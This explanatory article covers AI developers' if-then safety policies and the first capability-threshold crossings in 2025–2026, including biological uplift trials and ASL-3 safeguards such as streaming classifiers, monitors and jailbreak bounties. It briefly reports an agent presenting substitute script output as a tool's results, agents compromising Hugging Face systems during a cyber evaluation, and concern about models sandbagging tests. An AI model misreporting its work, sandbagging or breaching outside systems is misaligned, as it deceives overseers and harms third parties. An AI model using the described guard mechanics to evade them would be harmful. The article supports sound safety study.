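# First crossings of AI developers' capability thresholds and the choice to deploy with added safeguards

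## Conditional safety policies and the first crossings, 2025 to 2026

A conditional safety policy, also called an if-then commitment, is a published rule that an AI developer sets for itself. If one of its models reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company must have stated protections in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, continues to develop it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Most of the thresholds concern help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

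Anthropic released all its models under its baseline protections until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set, called ASL-3. It had not settled whether the model had reached the threshold for weapons assistance. This was a first crossing, meaning the first time a developer treats one of its models as having reached a given threshold, whether or not it has proved that the model did. Others followed at OpenAI. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that a model named Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later.

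Developers usually released their models with added protections, but not always. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and OpenAI suspended part of its training work that summer.

### The if-then idea

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional safety policies in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to implement them.

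His worked example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon as an expert adviser would. The developer may release such a model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

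The condition on release is meant to limit misuse by customers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. The condition on storage guards against theft of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone with a copy of them can undo the refusals. For the same reason, a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over what people do with the model.

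A developer also has to determine when a model has reached a capability threshold. The decisive experiment would be to give novices a model and basic equipment and instruct them to produce and release a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions about laboratory work. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but passing one does not show that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore recommended that protections come into force when tests suggest that the capability is near. A developer that follows this advice will sometimes protect a model that never had the dangerous capability, and it often will not be able to tell whether the protections were needed. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this uncertainty in 2025.

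Conditional commitments were attractive partly for political reasons. People who expected dangerous models soon and people who expected them late or never could sign the same commitment, since it requires little until the capability appears. That argument depends heavily on accurate tests. The commitment never takes effect if the tests miss a dangerous model, and it becomes needlessly burdensome if they constantly flag safe ones.

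### Where the policies came from

The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. Anthropic credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals with the framework its policy drew on, and METR credited Christiano with much of its document's intellectual content and Karnofsky with help on the framing.

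METR wanted a policy to cover five things: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed, the tests that would give early warning, the response if protections lagged, and a way for outsiders to check. If protections lagged, METR said, the developer should be prepared to pause further capability gains until they improved. In METR's bioweapons example, a developer that could not prevent misuse would have to withhold the model from its own staff as well as from the public. For capabilities on the scale of human extinction, METR thought a policy might have to include an indefinite pause.

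METR also allowed that a developer might continue scaling in some scenarios if it judged its rivals' scaling to be unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of stopping it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and offered them as a first step, not a substitute for regulation.

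Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The comparison fails at the higher levels because the more dangerous models, unlike the pathogens, did not yet exist. Anthropic therefore defined ASL-2 for its current models and ASL-3 for the next level of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It called this "building the airplane while flying it". It also committed to pausing scaling or delaying releases whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them.

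OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on December 18, 2023. It set four grades of capability, from low to critical. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below once mitigations were in place, and would further develop only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind's original framework, published in May 2024, was looser. It listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible mitigations, but left the company to decide case by case which mitigations to apply at each level.

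### Three frameworks compared

Revised versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) were in force by the spring of 2025, and the first crossings of biological capability thresholds took place under them.

| Developer and version | Name of the threshold | What the developer must do when a model reaches it | If the protections are not ready |
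|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Capability Threshold (for example CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | For CBRN-3, meet the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security, and confirm that the model is well short of the next threshold | Use interim measures that give the same assurance. Failing that, withdraw the model or, for security failures, delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security meets ASL-3 |
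| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High and Critical | High: security controls during development and safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | High: no release until safeguards suffice, with changed release conditions as an option. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, February 2025 | Critical Capability Level, with an alert threshold that gives early warning | At an alert: assess the risk and draw up a response plan. At the level itself: win internal approval of a safety case before general release | The response plan "may involve" putting release or development on hold |

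The companies' biological thresholds are similar but not identical. A model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. It reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a "novice" create a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's threshold requires significant help with scientific protocols, enough to substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. A model could plausibly reach one of these thresholds and not another, so crossings at different companies do not mark a single level of danger.

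OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots, so a model can still reach the High threshold when a competitor's model already gives the same help. OpenAI may later adjust its safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. Under its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do, and how well their makers guard them, when it assesses the risk that remains after mitigation. In 2023, Anthropic took a stricter approach and excluded rival language models from the baseline altogether, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom".

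The burden of proof also differs. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic foresaw that it might be unable to rule out a crossing for a substantial period, even if it also could not show that its models were near the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and may call for more research before making a recommendation. Google DeepMind's alert is weaker than either company's standard. It indicates that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests, and the company then investigates how close the model is.

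The three companies' policies were intended to lead to release with safeguards and were not mainly promises to stop. Anthropic stated in 2023 that it aimed to enable the safe use of more dangerous models rather than prohibit them, since the same models would probably have more valuable applications. In version 2.2 of its policy, it expected that withdrawing a model or deleting weights "should rarely be necessary", and it committed to choosing, among interim measures that were safe enough, the one that changed the customer's experience least. OpenAI's panel likewise aims for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Releasing a model after a crossing therefore does not by itself show that a company broke its commitment, and it is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough in each case.

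OpenAI's Critical threshold was the main exception. In April 2025, OpenAI had no list of safeguards for this threshold. Its framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had written one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

### Four possible responses

A developer that releases a model with safeguards makes it available to the public while trying to block dangerous uses. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used separate classifier models to check inputs and outputs for a narrow class of weapons-related material, and tightened security around the model's weights. Most customers could use the model as they would any other.

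A restricted release limits who can use a model or its most dangerous abilities. The policies allowed for such releases before any developer used one at a crossing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed sharing a less guarded version with trusted users, and OpenAI listed trust in the people with access as one possible reason to judge a release safe. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer restricting access to an entire model. The restriction on Astra was narrower. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to make the model widely available but give its most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers.

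A developer that delays a release may keep training the model and using it internally, so the delay does little to prevent theft of the weights, misuse by staff, or harmful actions the model takes on its own during development.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy separated decisions about release from decisions about a pause, which stops training or internal use. Once the company met the ASL-3 security standard, it could continue training even if it had not met the ASL-3 deployment standard. Crossing a biological capability threshold could therefore delay a launch for months without interrupting development of the next model.

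Only part of OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 can be credited to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed a security incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. On August 7, as a direct result of the threshold, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements.

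### The first crossings

The events below fall into three classes. In a declared crossing, the developer states that its model has reached a capability threshold. In a precautionary designation, the developer applies the protections for that threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has the capability. An alert warns only that the model may be near a threshold.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Status | Response |
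|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | CBRN-3 | Precautionary | Release under ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biological and chemical | Precautionary | Release with safeguards |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Critical Capability Level for CBRN | Alert only | Release |
| 2025 to 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (Anthropic) | AI R&D-4, automation of entry-level AI research | No crossing declared for Opus 4.6, but increasingly hard to rule out | Release, with a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 |
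| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High, cybersecurity | Precautionary | Release with safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Cybersecurity, without a formal threshold | No crossing declared | Restricted release |
| August to September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cybersecurity | Precautionary on August 7, declared by September 1 | Partial pause, delay, then release with limits on advanced cyber functions |

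Astra is the only model in the table whose developer declared a crossing. In the other cases, the developer either acted because it was unsure whether the model had reached a threshold or did not say that the model had reached one. The dates are limited evidence of how dangerous capabilities grew, because the date of a precautionary designation depends on the model, but also on how good the tests were and how much uncertainty the company would tolerate.

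Press coverage tended to miss the difference between finding that a model had crossed a threshold and adding safeguards in case it had. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) wrote that its classification meant the model could give novices meaningful help with biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this and had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Anthropic was just as guarded about whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and reserved the right to remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that the model had not.

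A precautionary designation changes the argument for releasing a model. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the launch, reports that ChatGPT agent performed much like OpenAI's earlier o3 on tests of dangerous capabilities. Before the designation, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe because they were not capable enough to do severe harm. With ChatGPT agent, its case rested on the safeguards for the first time, so a serious flaw in them would undermine the case for release. The same caution soon became routine. OpenAI used similar wording when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, and by August 2026 it was applying the High designation in both biology and cybersecurity to models offered in ordinary ChatGPT.

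Two of Anthropic's entries fit the if-then pattern poorly. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose release was the most restricted in the table, the concern was cyberattack. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep assessing, with no threshold or required safeguards, though it had mentioned tiered access and phased deployment as possible measures.

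METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies of this type, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Being listed indicates that a company has published a policy, but not whether it has ever treated a model as over one of its thresholds. The events in the table come only from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

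## How developers judged that a biological threshold had been reached

Developers cannot safely observe whether a model helps people build a weapon, so in 2025 they relied on indirect evidence. They gave their models written questions and laboratory problems, and had biosecurity experts press the models for dangerous help. Anthropic also compared how well people planned a weapon with and without the model. This evidence did not settle whether Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached their developers' thresholds.

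### The available tests

Tests made up of written questions are the cheapest to run, and their results are the easiest to compare between models. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers how to fix problems in complex virology experiments, and its questions often include an image to interpret. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider this test more informative than most because it targets practical knowledge. They have more doubts about ProtocolQA, in which a model must spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

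In some tests, a model is given software tools and a long task, such as working out how to obtain a virus, and passes only if it gets every part right. In red-teaming, experts spend hours or days trying to get the model to help with a weapon, then report where it would and would not be useful to an attacker. Red-teaming usually produces an expert opinion, with no score or pass mark.

A model can contain a great deal of knowledge without being much use to a novice. Anthropic therefore argues that evaluations should involve real people and compare the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. An uplift trial does this by comparing a group that works with the model to a control group that works without it. The uplift is how much better the first group does. Such trials were rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven developers,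 lists a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg also mention an earlier text-based trial of Meta's Llama 3.

Developers run many of these tests on "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual training to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Even then, a score is a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. OpenAI warns that better prompting, further training or different tools could reveal abilities that its tests missed.

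In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic divides its tests into two types. A rule-out test is an easy test of the kind Karnofsky described, in which only a failure is informative. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is good evidence of the capability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require human trials and are much harder to run. Anthropic later called the resulting uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity".

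### The weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4

As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the CBRN-3 threshold, a model reaches it if it can give people with only a basic scientific or technical education significant help in getting, making or using such weapons. Anthropic measured this assistance against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

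The most direct evidence came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic recruited through two outside firms. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

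In Anthropic's trial, the control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Before the trial, it had estimated that risk would remain acceptable with uplift of up to 2.8× and that uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. All participants' plans, with or without Claude, contained critical failures.

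Dividing 63 by 25 gives 2.52, so Anthropic's figure of 2.53 presumably comes from unrounded scores. The ratio is very uncertain, mainly because the control group's score is low and imprecise. Anthropic does not define its ± figures, but if they mark the limits of each group's true average, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12).

Those extremes assume that both averages are wrong by the full margin, in opposite directions. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio, gives a narrower range. If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals and the errors are independent, the ratio lies between about 1.6 and 5.4. If the figures are standard deviations among roughly nine participants per group, it lies between about 1.8 and 4.1. All of these ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not establish that the uplift was acceptable.

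It was even less suited to showing that the uplift was dangerous. Ho and Berg observe that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even perfect plans would have produced uplift of only 4×. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to meet, because the control group's score left room for a gain of only 0.75.

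A written plan is also a weak proxy for an attack, which requires materials, practical skill and persistence. Anthropic acknowledged this but kept a similar uplift threshold to be conservative.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, on the same day as Opus 4 but under its baseline ASL-2 protections. The two models' results on the main biological tests were as follows.

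| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.635 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
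| LAB-Bench, four sets of biology questions including ProtocolQA | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Designing DNA that evades synthesis companies' screening | A viable design that also evades screening | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

The question sets barely distinguished the models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tied on the weapons knowledge questions, one point below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Sonnet 3.7 had already scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a high score on it no longer indicated anything new.

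The longer tasks and the human evaluations showed a larger gap. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in mark on one virology task, counting the best of five attempts, and below it on the other. Anthropic found these results more concerning but did not conclude from them that the model had crossed the threshold. Some outside red-teamers also told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

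Anthropic justified leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 mostly by its similarity to Sonnet 3.7, which the company had already cleared. Sonnet 3.7's uplift on the same rubric was 1.53×, not far from Sonnet 4's 1.70×, and Deloitte's red-teamers found the two models similar.

But Sonnet 4 did not pass every rule-out test. Both its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's method is to evaluate further. If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, its uplift range is about 1.0 to 3.6, which also includes 2.8. The participants had also used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the outcome. Anthropic therefore relied on its judgement of the whole body of evidence both when it cleared Sonnet 4 and when it declined to clear Opus 4.

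### The "cannot rule out" rule

Opus 4's measured uplift was below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it close enough to that limit that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had acted on its best estimate alone, this trial would have counted in favor of ASL-2.

Under this approach, a company must show that a model is safe without added safeguards before leaving them off. Leaving a dangerous model unprotected could contribute to mass deaths, while protecting a model that did not need it costs money and blocks some legitimate biology questions. Because the possible harms are so unequal, even a modest chance that the model has crossed the threshold can justify safeguards.

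Under this rule, poor tests lead to more protection. A larger trial with the same average scores would have produced a narrower range for Opus 4's uplift, and might have shown that it was below 2.8×, so a company that finds its safeguards expensive has a reason to invest in better measurement. But the rule does not specify how much doubt is enough to require safeguards, as the treatment of Sonnet 4 illustrates, so a company could avoid them by declaring a weak result sufficient.

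Anthropic also had reasons besides the test results for activating ASL-3. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required, and it wanted to start improving them in use. Opus 4 might therefore have launched under ASL-3 even with somewhat lower scores.

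Anthropic did have to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the next threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programs with moderate resources. The evidence was clearer for this threshold. Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on creative biology questions and short computational tasks, and an expert who spent two days with it concluded that it was unlikely to help specialists to a seriously concerning degree.

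Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar rule. The company allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it still cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds protections accordingly. OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement, but the company reached a similar result with ChatGPT agent.

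### ChatGPT agent and the earlier o3

ChatGPT agent belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High in biology. The agent's tools for browsing and running code made little difference on most written tests.

On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models. All the models OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On a harder version of ProtocolQA with 108 open-ended questions, ChatGPT agent did better than the other models but scored below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. On questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is rarely written down, every model beat 80% of the PhD experts, but none reached the experts' consensus score.

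Web access made these scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds an answer online has not shown that it can solve the problem. OpenAI first reported 43% for o3 on the open-ended protocol questions, which would have put it just above the median expert, but lowered the figure after removing more of this contamination. OpenAI also cautioned that its 95% confidence intervals could be too narrow on small tests, because they capture how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same question but not all of the variation between questions.

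Eight SecureBio staff members examined ChatGPT agent separately. They found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks where searching many sources did not help, and better where it did. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. ChatGPT agent also handled complicated requests in a single exchange, combining background, experimental design and protocols. It had obvious weaknesses too. When it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

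OpenAI's biological evaluations did not include a controlled uplift trial. The closest equivalent was a survey of seven biosafety and biosecurity experts, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. Without a control group, the rating does not measure how much the model adds to what people could do without it.

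The experts saw the greatest potential for uplift among graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices. The experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and good judgement, and that the model's errors could make even someone with some experience waste months of work and thousands of dollars. They worried more about resourceful, persistent novices.

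OpenAI said it changed the designation because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but together they could move a model past the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat gradual progress, because a company that compares each model only with the one before it may never find a jump large enough to justify action, even when the total improvement is large.

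The same reasoning casts doubt on the earlier decisions, though. If ChatGPT agent was close enough to the threshold to need safeguards, o3 was probably not far from needing them. The improvement in literature search gave OpenAI some reason to treat the two models differently, but the published scores do not show when High safeguards became necessary.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the gap between an alert threshold and the Critical Capability Level above it as a "safety buffer". If a model does not reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

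Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) announced the company's first CBRN alert. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored higher than earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions. However, Google DeepMind treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. In longer answers, the model gave more detail and was sometimes more accurate, but it did not consistently get through every difficult step.

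The alert was based mainly on expert red-teaming, together with the model's general capabilities. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios from the standpoint of an attacker with few resources. They estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chances of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chances of success without the model varied, but they judged that at some stages the model helped substantially more than web searches.

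Google DeepMind said it needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level. Meanwhile, it added measures against misuse and wrote an internal safety case, an argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. Google DeepMind's framework required a safety case only at the critical level, so the company handled the release much as Anthropic and OpenAI had handled their precautionary designations, although it formally reported only an alert.

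The company's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro states that further analysis confirmed Deep Think had not reached the critical level.

Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger a CBRN alert in November, even though it outperformed Deep Think on parts of LAB-Bench. One likely reason is that the threshold had changed. The level applied to Deep Think depended on how much a model increased an attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions, and the new level required this increase to lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by gathering public information, which did not meet this standard. The lack of an alert therefore does not show that Gemini 3 Pro had less knowledge than Deep Think. Google DeepMind still kept its CBRN protections in place.

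Google DeepMind's response to its cybersecurity alerts is a clearer example of how it can investigate a warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger the cybersecurity alert. Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. These challenges tested individual steps in an attack, so the company also tested the model on 13 new ones that simulated complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none from start to finish, and the company concluded that it was below the critical level.

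Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert again in February 2026, with somewhat stronger abilities than its predecessor. Google DeepMind responded by testing it further, with and without its Deep Think mode, and again found it below the critical level. Because of the alert, the company also continued its protections, but it still offered the model through its consumer app and developer services.

Under its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind may also update the alert threshold after an alert if it finds that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This keeps alerts useful as models improve, but it also lets the company respond to one alert by moving the point at which the next occurs.

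The same framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk against both kinds of level. It also considers whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms on them, since a low score on any rule-out test is evidence that the model lacks a capability only if the model was trying to do well.

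### Saturated tests and laboratory trials

Ho and Berg argue that the tests published by mid-2025 did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Models had passed the expert baselines on most public biology benchmarks, but these benchmarks leave out so much of the real task that high scores are ambiguous. Companies had disclosed too little about most of their other tests for outsiders to judge them. Developers also have an incentive to test too little, because finding a dangerous capability creates extra work for them. Ho and Berg suggest that outside evaluators may therefore deserve more trust.

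A stronger objection from skeptics of the biological threat is that the main obstacles are physical. They argue that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and manual skill, which comes only with practice. Written tests measure neither. Ho and Berg accept much of this but think skeptics may overstate it, since expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories.

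They nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. The tests had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but they had made the danger plausible, which was enough under a "cannot rule out" rule. But if every new model passes the only available tests, the rule will apply to all of them and will no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones.

Later written trials had the same problem. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, reports a virology trial in which average scores rose from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model. The ratio, about 2.5, was almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, although the tasks differed. If a perfect plan scores 1, the control score of 0.27 limited the ratio to 3.7 at most. The number of critical failures was more informative. Plans averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos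 Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

Laboratory trials test the physical obstacles more directly. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped fund it. Novices attempted laboratory work related to a biological threat, some using language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others using only the internet. Google DeepMind published no figures from the trial, but counted it among the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give attackers enough help to cause additional severe harm. Because the participants had used an older model, the trial was only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

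Anthropic was also funding longer studies of practical skill when it released Opus 4. Ho and Berg point out that such studies can err in either direction. A study may exaggerate uplift if the task is too simple or the organizers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may understate uplift if it is much shorter than a real attempt or the participants are less determined than an attacker would be.

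## The safeguards added to the first biological releases

Anthropic and OpenAI both assumed that an attacker without expert training would need a model's help many times over weeks or months. They therefore designed their biological safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past a model's protections on most questions in a domain. An attacker who gets one forbidden answer by luck still has most of the work left to do, but a good universal jailbreak would let them use the model almost as if it had no protections.

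This assumption limits what the safeguards cover. Anthropic did not set out to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, although its filters often block them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges weaker protection against attackers who need only a little guidance, and against types of weapon the company did not focus on. Anthropic was also unsure whether a novice could quickly get a useful plan from a model and then spend months carrying it out alone.

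One argument for putting biology first is that a model can supply some of the knowledge that biological threats require. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who argued that materials are less of a barrier for biological threats than for nuclear and radiological ones. Security against biological threats therefore depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill.

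### One request under ASL-3

When a customer asks Claude Opus 4 a question about a virus, a separate language model called a classifier guard first checks the question for harmful content. If the question passes, Opus 4 begins to answer, unless its training leads it to refuse. A second classifier checks the answer as Opus 4 writes it.

The second check has to work on unfinished answers because customers see the text as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic used as the basis for the guards on Opus 4. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if this estimate passes a fixed threshold.

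To train the output classifier, the researchers gave it complete answers labeled harmful or harmless. The classifier estimates after each token how likely the answer is to be harmful, and training reduces the sum of the errors in all these estimates, so it learns to recognize a harmful answer from its opening. A lower blocking threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic can examine the exchange again later with offline monitors, which are more powerful classifiers that do not have to keep up with a live conversation. They are more accurate than the real-time guards but cannot block an answer the customer has already read. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks and to estimate how often the guards miss harmful material or block harmless requests. Privacy rules and data retention limits restrict what the monitors can examine.

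Anthropic also pays people to report jailbreaks. Its bug bounty offers between $1,500 and $26,000, with higher payments for jailbreaks that work on more questions and produce better answers. Anthropic estimates that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a top-rated jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. A jailbreak could still sell for more on the black market, so the company hired outside firms to watch for sales and said it might raise its payments if it was being outbid.

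When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of the attack and then retrain the classifier to block them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. After it trained a classifier on variations of the older half, the success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected some attacks to expose deeper weaknesses, which could take weeks or months to fix.

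Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The upper figure is 73 days a year. Short gaps in protection matter less if an attacker needs steady help for months, but an attacker could save questions for the days when a jailbreak works. The prediction was a judgement, and Anthropic published no measured rate to support it.

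Anthropic exempts some customers from certain real-time blocks, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that the classifiers would stop. It grants these exemptions to organizations it already has a relationship with, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can turn the classifiers back on. Because an attacker could steal an exempt customer's access key, the outside firms also look for leaked keys.

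### Training from a written list

Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. For Opus 4, the list covered prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but were relevant to the weapons Anthropic was worried about.

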